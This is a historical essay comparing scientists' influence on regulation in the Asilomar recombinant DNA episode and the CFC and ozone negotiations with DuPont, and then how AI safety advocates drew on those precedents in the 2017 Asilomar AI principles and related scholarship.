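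Even so, the rules changed as evidence came in, which many regulations never do. Walters admits that the rules could have changed faster. The 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year but did not clearly explain how to make revisions. Containment also slowed some of the experiments that could have shown it was unnecessary. By 1979 Singer, one of the first to urge caution, was complaining that NIH was moving too slowly.

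### Patents and insulin

In May 1974, Niels Reimers of Stanford's technology licensing office read a newspaper article about how Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had put frog DNA into bacteria. The article suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin, and Reimers persuaded Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen filled in the university's disclosure form in June. Berg's letter asking other scientists to hold back appeared in July, signed by Cohen and Boyer, and Stanford filed the patent application in November.

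Berg knew about the patent application before Asilomar, because Morrow had written to him in January 1975 to object that it did not name Morrow as an inventor. Most participants did not know about it. According to Matthew Cobb, a historian whom Yi cites, Berg worried that news of the patent might derail the discussion of safety. Cohen told Stanford's lawyer that he would not gain personally. But participants weighing his arguments against restrictions would have wanted to know that his university hoped to license the method.

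Cohen later defended the patent as a way to make industry safer, since Stanford could require companies to follow the NIH guidelines in return for a licence. But the patent office did not issue the patent until December 1980, so Stanford had no licences to withhold during the most competitive years.

In those years several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. Boyer founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976. At UCSF, Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory, was working with rat DNA. From January to March 1977 he used the plasmid pBR322, which he thought NIH had cleared, but the NIH director had not yet certified it. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept studying the clones and found that one contained part of the insulin gene. It eventually destroyed them. The group then reported in *Science* that it had succeeded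 with a certified plasmid. Critics doubted this account because it left only three weeks between the certification and the end of the experiment.

The breach does not appear to have endangered anyone, but it matters because NIH did not find it. The university investigated after rumours spread, and an observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The episode weakens the evidence that scientists had kept to the earlier moratorium, because that also relied on trust.

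The rules did affect Genentech. They required a P4 laboratory for work with natural human insulin DNA, and Boyer did not want to work in one. Genentech therefore paid chemists at the City of Hope hospital to build an insulin gene from its chemical parts. An artificial gene could not carry an unknown human virus, so the strict rules did not apply. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech's bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar someone else might have made it first.

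### Cambridge and Congress

NIH published its guidelines on the same day that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a P3 laboratory that Harvard planned to build. Some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory and had taken their case to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. In July 1976 the council halted all P3 and P4 experiments with recombinant DNA in the city for three months, and later extended the halt.

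The city also appointed a panel of residents, which included a nurse, an engineer and a nun but no molecular biologists. They spent months questioning experts on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions such as checking the bacteria for contamination. The council turned this advice into a law that covered companies as well as universities.

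The panel reached a decision close to that of NIH, although many scientists had feared that the public would panic and ban the work. It showed that people outside the field could understand the questions, though it was only one panel, in a city full of universities, and its members could build on rules that scientists had already written. Its decision also bound private laboratories, which NIH could not do.

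Congress tried to do the same for the whole country. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an independent national commission to regulate all recombinant DNA work, whoever paid for it. A rival bill in the House of Representatives left more power with the health department. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against strict controls, and Cohen was among the most active opponents. They argued that new evidence, including evidence from the Falmouth meeting, had made legislation unnecessary. Kennedy dropped his bill that autumn. Supporters in the House tried again in 1978, but neither chamber voted on a bill.

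### The critics and the defenders

Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher of science who had sat on the Cambridge panel, criticised Asilomar in his history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). He objected to the limits on discussion, the treatment of dissent and the way Berg chose the participants. The organisers could have asked medical bodies to nominate experts on infection, issued an open call for papers, or invited groups concerned with the environment and workers' safety. They did invite Jonathan Beckwith, a member of the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested instead. The group sent an open letter calling for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it.

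The historian Susan Wright took the argument further in *Molecular Politics* (1994). At NIH's public hearing in February 1976, critics had asked for more evidence about the risks, rules that covered private research and more public representation, but NIH published guidelines close to what its scientific advisers had recommended. At later meetings, experts agreed that the risks were small. Wright argued that they had concentrated on whether K12 could start an epidemic and paid less attention to the risks to workers who handled it, at a time when scientists wanted to prevent legislation.

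Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the ethics and politics of biology, wrote in 2015 that inviting more people to Asilomar would not have solved the problem. In his view, the meeting established a pattern in which scientists decide what is at stake in a new technology, and the public may react only to the risks scientists have identified. By the time anyone else can ask whether society wants the technology, scientists are already working out how to proceed.

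The critics have good evidence that the scientists' interests influenced the agenda. The exclusion of weapons also looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar while it was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. A discussion among biologists would probably not have stopped that programme.

Walters replies that the critics are quibbling over details. In 1975 nobody could estimate the risks, and biologists chose to disclose them before anyone had been harmed. He contrasts this with the reassurances officials gave about blood supplies early in the AIDS epidemic. Even Krimsky accepted that a more open process might have lost control of the issues. Fredrickson adds that it would be unfair to judge the conference by what happened later, such as the absence of accidents or the value of the research.

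This is a good defence of the decision to begin with safety, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the other questions out of the later rules, since NIH had 16 months to consider them before it issued its guidelines. The charge that Asilomar helped to prevent legislation is also only partly right. Opponents of the bills could point to a working set of rules, but without the scientists' public warnings Congress would have had little reason to consider legislation in 1977.

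### Influence without much co-optation

The biologists had more counterfactual influence than any group of nuclear scientists had on a treaty. They told NIH about a danger that few people outside the field could have recognised, asked for a committee and got one, and then supplied its first rules. Some restrictions would probably have come anyway, because NIH had set up a biohazards committee for its own laboratories in 1972 and anxiety about tumour viruses was growing. But without the 1974 letter, they would probably have come later and covered less, and they would have been less likely to include Brenner's weakened bacteria.

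The scientists had advantages that few experts have. They could impose the first halt on themselves, and the decision-maker, NIH, already relied on them to distribute its money. Most of them asked for permission to continue carefully, so NIH did not have to give up anything it wanted. Their influence on policy is also weak evidence that they improved safety. The experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than the scientists had feared, and there is no evidence that the rules prevented an outbreak.

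Co-optation is harder to find here, because no outside organisation had to win the experts over. NIH gave scientists a large part in regulating their own work, much as the federal agency Selznick studied in the Tennessee Valley shared real power with local colleges whose support it needed. Over the next six years, NIH's rules moved towards what most of the scientists wanted. The evidence justified much of that change, but the scientists whom the rules restricted also did much to decide what it meant.

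Commercial interests are a more plausible source of co-optation. Yi finds that by the late 1970s arguments about patents and competition had largely displaced arguments about safety. Boyer and Cohen may have had a stake in the technology while helping to set limits on it. But Berg, who led the effort, had reservations about patenting academic work, and many scientists without a company wanted looser rules so they could do their experiments.

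In late 1978, after pressure from the secretary of health, NIH enlarged its committee to include more people from outside science. The new members had some real authority, even though NIH was already loosening the rules and could have used them only to reassure the public. A former congressman, Ray Thornton, became chairman. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining guidelines voluntary. Thornton and Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee.

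## Ozone scientists and the chemical industry, 1974 to 1990

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that companies once sold for refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays, plastic foams and cleaning solvents. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would damage the ozone layer high in the atmosphere. Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light.

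Berg's group could halt its own experiments, but Molina and Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, could not halt the production of CFCs, which chemical companies made. DuPont, the largest producer, had about half of the American market and a quarter of the world's. It resisted regulation until 1986, then supported limits, and in March 1988 promised to stop making CFCs. By June 1990 governments had agreed that industrialised countries would end production by 2000. Researchers disagree about how much DuPont changed its position because of the scientists and how much because it expected to earn more from substitutes.

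### How chlorine destroys ozone

James Lovelock, a British scientist, built a device sensitive enough to detect traces of CFCs, and in the early 1970s he found that almost everything ever released was still in the air. Molina and Rowland worked out where they would go. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not dissolve in rain, so they drift slowly up into the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground. The ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule. The atom then starts a cycle of two reactions:

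1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen.
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom, and the two oxygen atoms pair up and release the chlorine.

Together the reactions turn O₃ + O into 2O₂. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react with another ozone molecule. It stops destroying ozone for a while if it reacts with something else, such as methane, and it leaves the stratosphere for good only when one of the resulting compounds sinks and washes out in rain. If the chance of leaving for good is *q* in each cycle, the atom destroys about 1/*q* ozone molecules on average, a number chemists often put at around 100,000.

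Predicting how much ozone the world will lose is much harder, because the chlorine compounds react with many other gases. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, counts at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 processes driven by light. Most computer models included no more than about 150 of these in total. Their results also depended on the assumed growth in CFC use. Models predicted 90% more harm to health with growth of 2.5% a year than with growth of 1.2%.

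As chemists measured the reactions better, predictions of ozone loss rose and fell. At the end of the 1970s the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1983 its estimate was 2% to 4%. DuPont pointed to these changes as a reason to wait for better science.

### The aerosol ban and the years of waiting

In 1974 a DuPont vice-president, Raymond McCarthy, told Congress that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large companies. In full-page newspaper advertisements in 1975, DuPont's chairman promised that the company was "prepared to stop production" of CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. DuPont repeated the promise to Congress. It did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, so DuPont could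 decide for itself when the condition had been met.

*There's Money in the Air*, by Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), describes how DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for research. Consumers acted sooner, and in June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required warning labels. In 1978 the federal government banned CFCs in almost all aerosols. Smith (1998), in an article on the ethics of DuPont's strategy, estimates that the company lost a third of its CFC business.

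The scientists influenced this decision mainly by alarming shoppers, much as fallout had alarmed the public before the test ban. Haas's general theory describes experts gaining influence through uncertain officials, but that route played little part here. CFC sprays were also fairly easy to give up, since other gases, pumps and roll-on sticks could replace most of them.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend controls to refrigeration, foams and solvents, and DuPont helped to set up a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose this. The EPA did not adopt the proposal. The Alliance was probably only partly responsible, because the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, the public had lost interest after the aerosol ban, and the Academy's predictions of ozone loss were falling. DuPont also stopped paying for research on substitutes.

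### Research that the companies paid for

The manufacturers began pooling money for research in 1972, before Molina and Rowland published their theory. They worked through the Fluorocarbon Program Panel, a committee of the Chemical Manufacturers Association. By Smith's figures, DuPont spent about $1 million a year on atmospheric science over the following decade.

The panel chose and oversaw the projects, but university scientists carried out most of them and published the results in ordinary peer-reviewed journals. The companies therefore had much more control over which questions were funded than over the answers. In 1978, for example, the panel began to fund the Atmospheric Lifetime Experiment, a chain of measuring stations. The companies had hoped that some unknown process might remove CFCs before they reached the stratosphere. The experiment found that the gases survive for many decades,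 as Molina and Rowland had assumed, and the scientists published this finding. Its publication is better evidence of independence than a statement of principle would be, though published papers can't show which proposals the panel turned down.

Through the trade association, DuPont also helped to develop a reliable system for reporting how much CFC the manufacturers produced. Atmospheric modellers needed these totals and could get them only from the companies, as evaluators of AI models now depend on developers for access.

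Neither Rowland and Molina nor the British Antarctic Survey had needed industry money for their ozone research. The Survey, a government institute, had been measuring ozone since the 1950s and was about to make the next important finding.

Company scientists also took part in the official assessments. The best known was Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist who moved to DuPont in 1983 from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal research agency. McFarland (2007) told Congress that DuPont had also lent him to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) for two years. He belonged to the same scientific circle as the people warning about CFCs, and he was paid by the largest CFC producer. DuPont could decide what to do with his advice, but it did not control the assessments he served on, because government agencies such as NASA organised them and published the conclusions.

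### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments negotiated slowly through UNEP from 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide aerosol ban, and had mostly introduced bans at home already. The European Community preferred the limit on factories' capacity that it had already adopted, which its producers could meet with little trouble because they had capacity to spare. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not restrict CFCs.

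Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about a third lower each southern spring than in earlier decades. Nobody had predicted this. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

The models had left out chemical reactions on solid surfaces. In 1986 the chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed an explanation, which she recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer*. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, two fairly harmless chlorine compounds react and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms, which destroy ozone very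 quickly.

Other scientists thought unusual winds had caused the hole, and the negotiators agreed to leave it out of their calculations until somebody could explain it. They relied instead on a three-volume assessment that NASA, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and other agencies had prepared in 1985. It showed that continued growth in CFC emissions would eventually cause serious ozone losses.

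In June 1986 McFarland and Joseph Steed, DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs, ran similar models with DuPont's own forecasts. CFC use was growing again by several per cent a year, and they found significant ozone loss in almost every case. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. In September DuPont announced that it now supported an international agreement to limit emissions. It said that the evidence showed no immediate danger from current emissions, but that scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth. It also said it could produce substitutes in volume in about five years if it had the right incentives, which neither the market nor regulation had provided.

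At about the same time, EPA officials said that emissions had to fall by 85%. The two positions rested on much the same science but addressed different questions. Suppose that *E* is the amount of a CFC emitted each year, that the air already holds 15*E*, and that the CFC lasts 100 years in the air on average. The air then loses a hundredth of what it holds, or 0.15*E*, each year. The total rises by 0.85*E* a year, so emissions have to fall by 85% just to stop the rise. If emissions stay constant, the amount in the air keeps growing until it is between six and seven times as large. A freeze would therefore prevent the ozone losses that came from rapid growth in emissions, but it would not stop chlorine from building up.

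The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, fell between the two. The parties agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then cut it in stages to half its 1986 level by the end of the century. They defined consumption as production plus imports, minus exports and amounts destroyed, so they could count what each country used without tracking every refrigerator. In the example above, a 50% cut would still let the amount in the air more than triple.

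### March 1988

In late 1986 NASA and other agencies set up the Ozone Trends Panel to find out whether ozone was already declining outside Antarctica. Earlier studies had found no clear trend. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Rowland led the chapter on ground-based measurements, and his doctoral student Neil Harris did much of the analysis. Harris described the work to the historian Keynyn Brysse in *Neil Harris* (2009).

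He began with the record from Arosa, Switzerland, which goes back to 1926. For each month of the year, he compared the average before 1970 with the average afterwards. The losses appeared mainly in winter. Earlier researchers had missed them because they had combined all the months and latitudes and given less weight to winter measurements, which vary more.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could hide. Suppose ozone fell by 6% in winter, with a margin of error of three percentage points, and did not change in summer, with a margin of one point. A statistician who weights each season by one over the square of its margin of error gives winter a weight of 1/9 and summer a weight of 1. The combined loss is then 0.6%, a tenth of the winter loss.

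The members also had to decide which instruments to trust. Walter Komhyr had looked after the calibration of the American ground instruments since the early 1960s. At the first meeting he did not explain his methods very well, but he said enough to worry NASA's scientists, who checked their satellite and found that a plate used to calibrate it had deteriorated. At a later meeting Komhyr went through his work for about an hour, and nobody could find a mistake in it. Harris remembered McFarland and the NASA scientist Richard Stolarski as especially good at asking questions that moved the argument forward. McFarland, the manufacturer's scientist, was thus helping to test the evidence for a chapter led by Rowland, whom the industry had spent years contradicting.

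The events of that spring followed one another quickly:

- On 22 February three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its promise from the 1970s.
- On 4 March DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts.
- On 15 March the panel announced its results. Ozone over a broad band of the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969, and by up to about 6% in winter.
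- On 24 March DuPont said that it would stop making CFCs.

These losses were several times larger than the models had predicted. By then scientists could also explain the Antarctic hole. C&EN (1988), a chemical industry magazine, reported that flights in September 1987, which the manufacturers' association helped pay for, had found chlorine monoxide at about 500 times its normal level where ozone disappeared.

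McFarland and Steed recommended cutting production as soon as the panel's results were public. They told Joseph Glas, the head of DuPont's CFC division, that the ozone layer could recover only if production almost ceased. Senior managers agreed within a week. Malloy, the vice-president for external affairs, argued that another producer would announce its withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

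Heckert rejected cuts only 11 days before the panel reported, even though one of his own scientists, McFarland, was a member. McFarland may have kept the findings confidential, as he would have had to do to keep the panel's trust. Or managers may have known that bad news was coming and preferred to wait until it was public. The first explanation fits the speed of the recommendation better, but both are possible.

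The promise had limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, or about 2% of its sales. DuPont gave no date for stopping and said that substitutes for refrigeration were about five years away, the same estimate it had given in 1986. It was still making some CFCs in 1995 and said the US government had asked it to.

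### The London amendments and the technology panel

Governments revised the treaty much sooner than the 1987 timetable required. In London in June 1990, they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, with more time for developing countries. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of all CFCs, and developing countries would not give up cheap refrigeration without help. The industrialised countries therefore set up a fund to pay for the change, but they refused to make companies license their technology, which protected DuPont and its competitors.

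The Montreal Protocol had given the experts a formal role. It required the parties to review their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Governments decided how to respond to the reports. Stephen Andersen, an EPA official and former environmental activist, helped found and lead the technology and economics panel, which recruited many of its members from companies that made or used CFCs. In 1989 the technology experts concluded that countries could cut use of the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000.

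Engineers from industry knew which substitutes worked, but their employers stood to gain or lose from what they said. A CFC producer could exaggerate the difficulty of a quick phase-out or promote its own replacement. The main safeguard was that companies had different interests. For example, DuPont expected to sell a replacement to electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, but many switched to water-based cleaning or changed their process so that the boards did not need cleaning. Engineers from these firms could tell the panel that neither the CFC nor DuPont's replacement was necessary.

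Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, sees companies as more powerful than this suggests. He argues that governments never seriously considered developing their own substitutes, so they had to rely on the companies to tell them how quickly they could cut CFCs. He also notes that national positions followed company plans. DuPont and some others invested in both hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone much less than CFCs, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The British producer ICI concentrated on HFCs. By the early 1990s European governments, except France, were asking for an early end to HCFCs, while the United States wanted to keep them longer.

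### Why DuPont changed its position

Haas gives the scientists most of the credit. In his account, atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials formed an epistemic community that gathered evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the policies. He argues that this community changed the choices facing everyone else by winning over the United States and DuPont. He based his account on more than 35 interviews, including some with DuPont executives in July 1988.

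Haas's definition of the community makes it easier to conclude that the community influenced American policy. His chart of its members, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Molina, Rowland and Farman, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, the American diplomats responsible for the negotiations. If the officials who made the policy belong to the community, its influence on that policy is unsurprising. DuPont is a better test because the company was clearly outside the community until 1986. The community could plausibly have influenced DuPont through McFarland, whose role resembles that of the ecologists who took posts in Mediterranean ministries.

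Maxwell and Briscoe think money explains more of DuPont's decision. CFCs had become cheap, standard products with low profits, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would never choose the substitutes while CFCs were on sale, so a market for them depended on a law. DuPont also feared that Congress or the EPA would impose strict rules on American companies alone, as the government had done with aerosols. An international treaty would bind its European competitors too. In their account, DuPont made its real decision in 1986 and only moved faster in March 1988.

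Karen Litfin, a political scientist, doubts that the facts alone could have settled the matter. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she argues that "knowledge brokers", people who carry research from scientists to policymakers, influenced the outcome by choosing how to present it. For example, EPA staff got their figure of 85% by asking what would stop chlorine from rising. That was a simpler question than how much ozone the world would lose, and the answer justified much larger cuts. Litfin also thinks the ozone hole made caution seem reasonable, even though negotiators had officially set the hole aside. Her account explains how the same evidence could support a freeze or a near-ban, but it explains less about why DuPont moved from one to the other within three weeks, when the evidence itself had changed.

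Edward Parson, whose history of the ozone treaties includes the chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), stresses the institutions that assessed the evidence. Before 1985, each government could choose whichever of the rival national reports it liked. The joint international assessment of 1985 made this harder, and the Trends Panel then settled a dispute that individual papers had left open. Parson argues that findings carry weight once a body that all sides accept has judged them. This fits the events of March 1988 well. DuPont could easily have disputed Harris's analysis alone, because Harris was a doctoral student whose supervisor had been warning about CFCs for 14 years. The panel was much harder for DuPont to dispute because the company's own scientist had served on it.

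The date of the announcement fits both accounts. DuPont would have acted just after the panel reported if it was following the science, but also if it was following its profits, because the report made stricter regulation almost certain. Bedsole's testimony does little to decide between the accounts, because managers had already considered the commercial side in 1986 and may not have needed to discuss it again.

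DuPont's research spending is better evidence of when it committed itself to substitutes. If it had done so by 1986, it should have begun to invest heavily in them then. Falkner says it revived its research programme that year. But according to Smith, DuPont spent less than half its usual share of sales on this research until 1988, when it had a treaty to guarantee the market. Falkner reports that it spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. The low early spending also counts against European producers' suspicion that DuPont had secretly made a technical breakthrough. DuPont seems to have kept its options open in 1986 and committed itself only after the Montreal Protocol and the panel's report.

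Maxwell and Briscoe say the European companies had the same long-term interest in substitutes as DuPont, but these companies resisted strong controls through most of the negotiations. So an interest in substitutes was not enough to make a company support a treaty. DuPont had its own atmospheric scientists, which supports Haas's explanation. But it also faced bills in the Senate and had already lost its American aerosol business, while the European companies still had theirs, which supports Maxwell and Briscoe's. To separate the two explanations, a historian would need to find a company with similar scientific advice but no threat of regulation, or internal papers showing what earnings DuPont's managers expected before they heard from McFarland and Steed.

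DuPont's behaviour over HCFCs is the clearest evidence of its motives, because here its investments conflicted with the science. HCFCs still carried some chlorine to the stratosphere, and environmental groups wanted to ban many of them. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs, and in 1990 it warned Congress against assuming that other technologies could replace them soon. Congress limited them anyway, and DuPont then accepted controls on the most harmful ones. DuPont's argument was reasonable, because a faster ban might have kept CFCs in use for longer. But the company was much quicker to accept scientific advice when it had a new product to sell.

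The commercial explanation therefore shows why DuPont could afford to agree, but the company only faced the decision because of the scientists' work. Nobody would have needed a substitute for CFCs if Molina and Rowland had not shown that CFCs were dangerous. Without the Trends Panel, DuPont would probably have given up CFCs some years later, under pressure from a slower series of treaties. The scientists' counterfactual influence was strong, perhaps the strongest of any group of experts since 1945, although it worked partly by changing what was profitable.

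### Whether industry money delayed action

Company-funded research improved the science. It confirmed that CFCs last for decades, gave modellers reliable production figures and helped explain the Antarctic ozone hole. After 1987 the producers also shared the cost of testing substitutes for toxicity, which saved time. There is little sign that the money bought favourable results.

But the companies also used the research as a reason to wait. DuPont asked for two or three years in 1975 and was still asking for more research in the early 1980s. The request did not stop the aerosol ban. Low predictions of ozone loss and an unsympathetic administration would probably have held up further controls in those later years anyway, but the lobbying made it easier for the government to do nothing, and CFC production returned to its earlier peak. The world made 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs in 1985, according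 to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, so each year at that rate added about a million tonnes.

DuPont's decision to stop developing substitutes may have done more damage than anything it said about the science. It had published a list of promising compounds in 1980, and it estimated in 1986 that testing them and building factories would take about five years. If it had kept developing them, some might have been ready by the time Farman reported the ozone hole. Smith puts DuPont's spending on this work in the 1970s at $3 million to $4 million a year, while Falkner puts it at about $70 million for the second half of the decade, but both agree that it then collapsed. DuPont had no reason to continue, because customers would not pay more for a safer chemical and no government was requiring them to.

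## AI researchers adopt the precedents, 2015 to 2024

People worried about severe risks from AI looked mainly to the molecular biologists of 1975 and the nuclear arms controllers as historical models. In 2015 Katja Grace published a study of the biologists' conference at Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held a meeting on AI at the same conference centre, where participants agreed on 23 principles. By 2020 scholars were arguing that AI researchers already formed an epistemic community with influence over companies and governments. Critics replied that the community was narrow and divided, and had too many ties to the companies it hoped to influence.

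### Grace's comparison

Grace worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in California that studies how to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) asked whether it was realistic to prepare for such a danger. She talked to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, about what made AI safety work look unpromising to him, and picked six features to examine. If the biologists at Asilomar had succeeded despite the same difficulties, those difficulties would be a weaker reason for pessimism about AI.

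| Feature that makes success look unlikely | Grace's finding on Asilomar | Her comparison with AI |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is new | Mostly present. The organisms were new, but scientists had experience of mutants and of species moved between continents | AI risk is probably newer |
| Few eminent scientists are worried | Absent. Leading molecular biologists organised the response, though others disagreed | AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk |
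| The prediction is complex | Present. Scientists relied on intuition and speculation | Neither is clearly simpler |
| The precautions are useful only if the danger is real | Mostly present, except that general laboratory safety improved | Hard to compare |
| People get little feedback on whether precautions work | Present. Nobody could recall an escaped pathogen | Similar, as far as she could tell |
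| Action starts 15 years or more before the danger | Absent. Scientists were ready to do the experiments | The largest difference |

The two missing features weaken the comparison a good deal. People can act on a danger much more easily when respected colleagues are worried about it and the experiment is due to start next month. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away.

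We also can't tell from Asilomar whether its precautions would have worked, because the danger turned out to be close to non-existent. Grace considered what might have happened if it had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve that rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half of the illness. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they raise the average wait for the disaster from one month to two. An average wait of a century would require procedures that cut the rate by a factor of 1,200. Moderate precautions therefore help much less against a disaster that can happen only once, which is the kind that most concerns the AI safety community.

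Grace collected explanations of why the meeting was effective, mostly from people who took part, and did not rank them. Baltimore and Paul Berg thought it succeeded because they kept to scientific questions. Berg added that sessions on the science kept people interested, and that the journalists in the room stopped the meeting from looking secretive. Funding agencies made the resulting rules compulsory for most researchers. Fear of lawsuits and legislation pushed the participants towards agreement. The field was small, and few companies yet had a stake in it. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach now because competition and commercial pressure have increased.

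She herself put most weight on informal pressure among colleagues, which had produced the moratorium before any agency required it. But she found that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while accepting that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose phone call to Berg started the debate, said he would probably have explained away the danger if his own work had been at stake.

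The two main differences between AI and Asilomar have narrowed since 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on deep learning, signed a statement in May 2023 warning of extinction from AI, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. Many people who build the systems now treat the danger as near enough to prepare for. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had asked the US government to help develop the means to slow AI down if necessary. Commercial involvement in AI, however, has moved much further from the conditions of 1975.

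### The 2017 meeting

Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists more than 150 attendees of the institute's meeting, including Grace. Among them were Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI; Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind; Yann LeCun of Facebook; and Google co-founder Larry Page. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, gave a talk. Economists, philosophers, lawyers and representatives of Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union also attended.

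AI companies were involved in the event from the start. Three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee worked at Microsoft, Google or IBM. The sponsors included Elon Musk, then co-chairman of OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the first Pugwash conferences, had no comparable interest in the weapons the scientists discussed. Like the Pugwash organisers, the institute tried to let people speak freely, and published recordings only with the speaker's approval.

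The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers arrived at the principles. They compiled a long list of opinions from existing reports, looked for overlaps, and condensed it into a draft. They surveyed the people they had invited, then revised the draft. At the meeting, small groups discussed the principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all participants which versions they supported, and kept 23 principles that each had at least 90% support.

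The 90% threshold was demanding for any single principle, but meeting it does not show that 90% of participants accepted the whole list. If a tenth of participants had rejected each of the 23 principles, the average participant would have rejected 2.3 of them, and every participant could have rejected at least one. A high threshold also favours wording that people can interpret in different ways. One principle advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the list, agreed with this principle but worried that it implied superhuman AI was imminent, and he was more concerned about jobs and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, another signatory, took it as a reason to prepare for AI to become as capable as possible.

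Hassabis and Sutskever were among the lab leaders who signed the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute at one point counted 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others as signatories. None of them took on an enforceable duty. Under one principle, systems able to improve themselves rapidly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures", but the signatories did not specify the measures or appoint anyone to check them. The Future of Life Institute (2017) quoted in its newsletter the organisers' hope that the principles would provide "aspirational goals". California's legislature endorsed the principles the following year in a resolution, which did not bind the companies either. The biologists' statement of 1975, by contrast, became a condition of federal grants almost at once.

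The principles may still have influenced what other groups wrote, since more than a dozen similar lists followed. But many of the same people helped write those lists, and public worry about AI was growing anyway, so the lists are weak evidence that the principles made a difference.

### Expertise and bargaining power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) made the most direct case that AI researchers form an influential epistemic community. Belfield defined the community broadly to include researchers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, mostly in the United States and Europe. This group is much larger than the AI safety community, and much of its activity concerned weapons and working conditions.

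Belfield grouped Mai'a Cross's conditions for expert influence under five headings and found that all of them favoured the AI community:

- The issue was new, complex and politically prominent.
- Researchers could reach senior people in companies and governments.
- They had respected data on some questions, such as how often software makes biased decisions. They had none on the human cost of autonomous weapons, which nobody had yet deployed.
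- They had joined the debate early, while its terms were still open.
- They had high status and seemed more united than their opponents.

He expected these advantages to shrink as the issue became more familiar and more political, but not to disappear.

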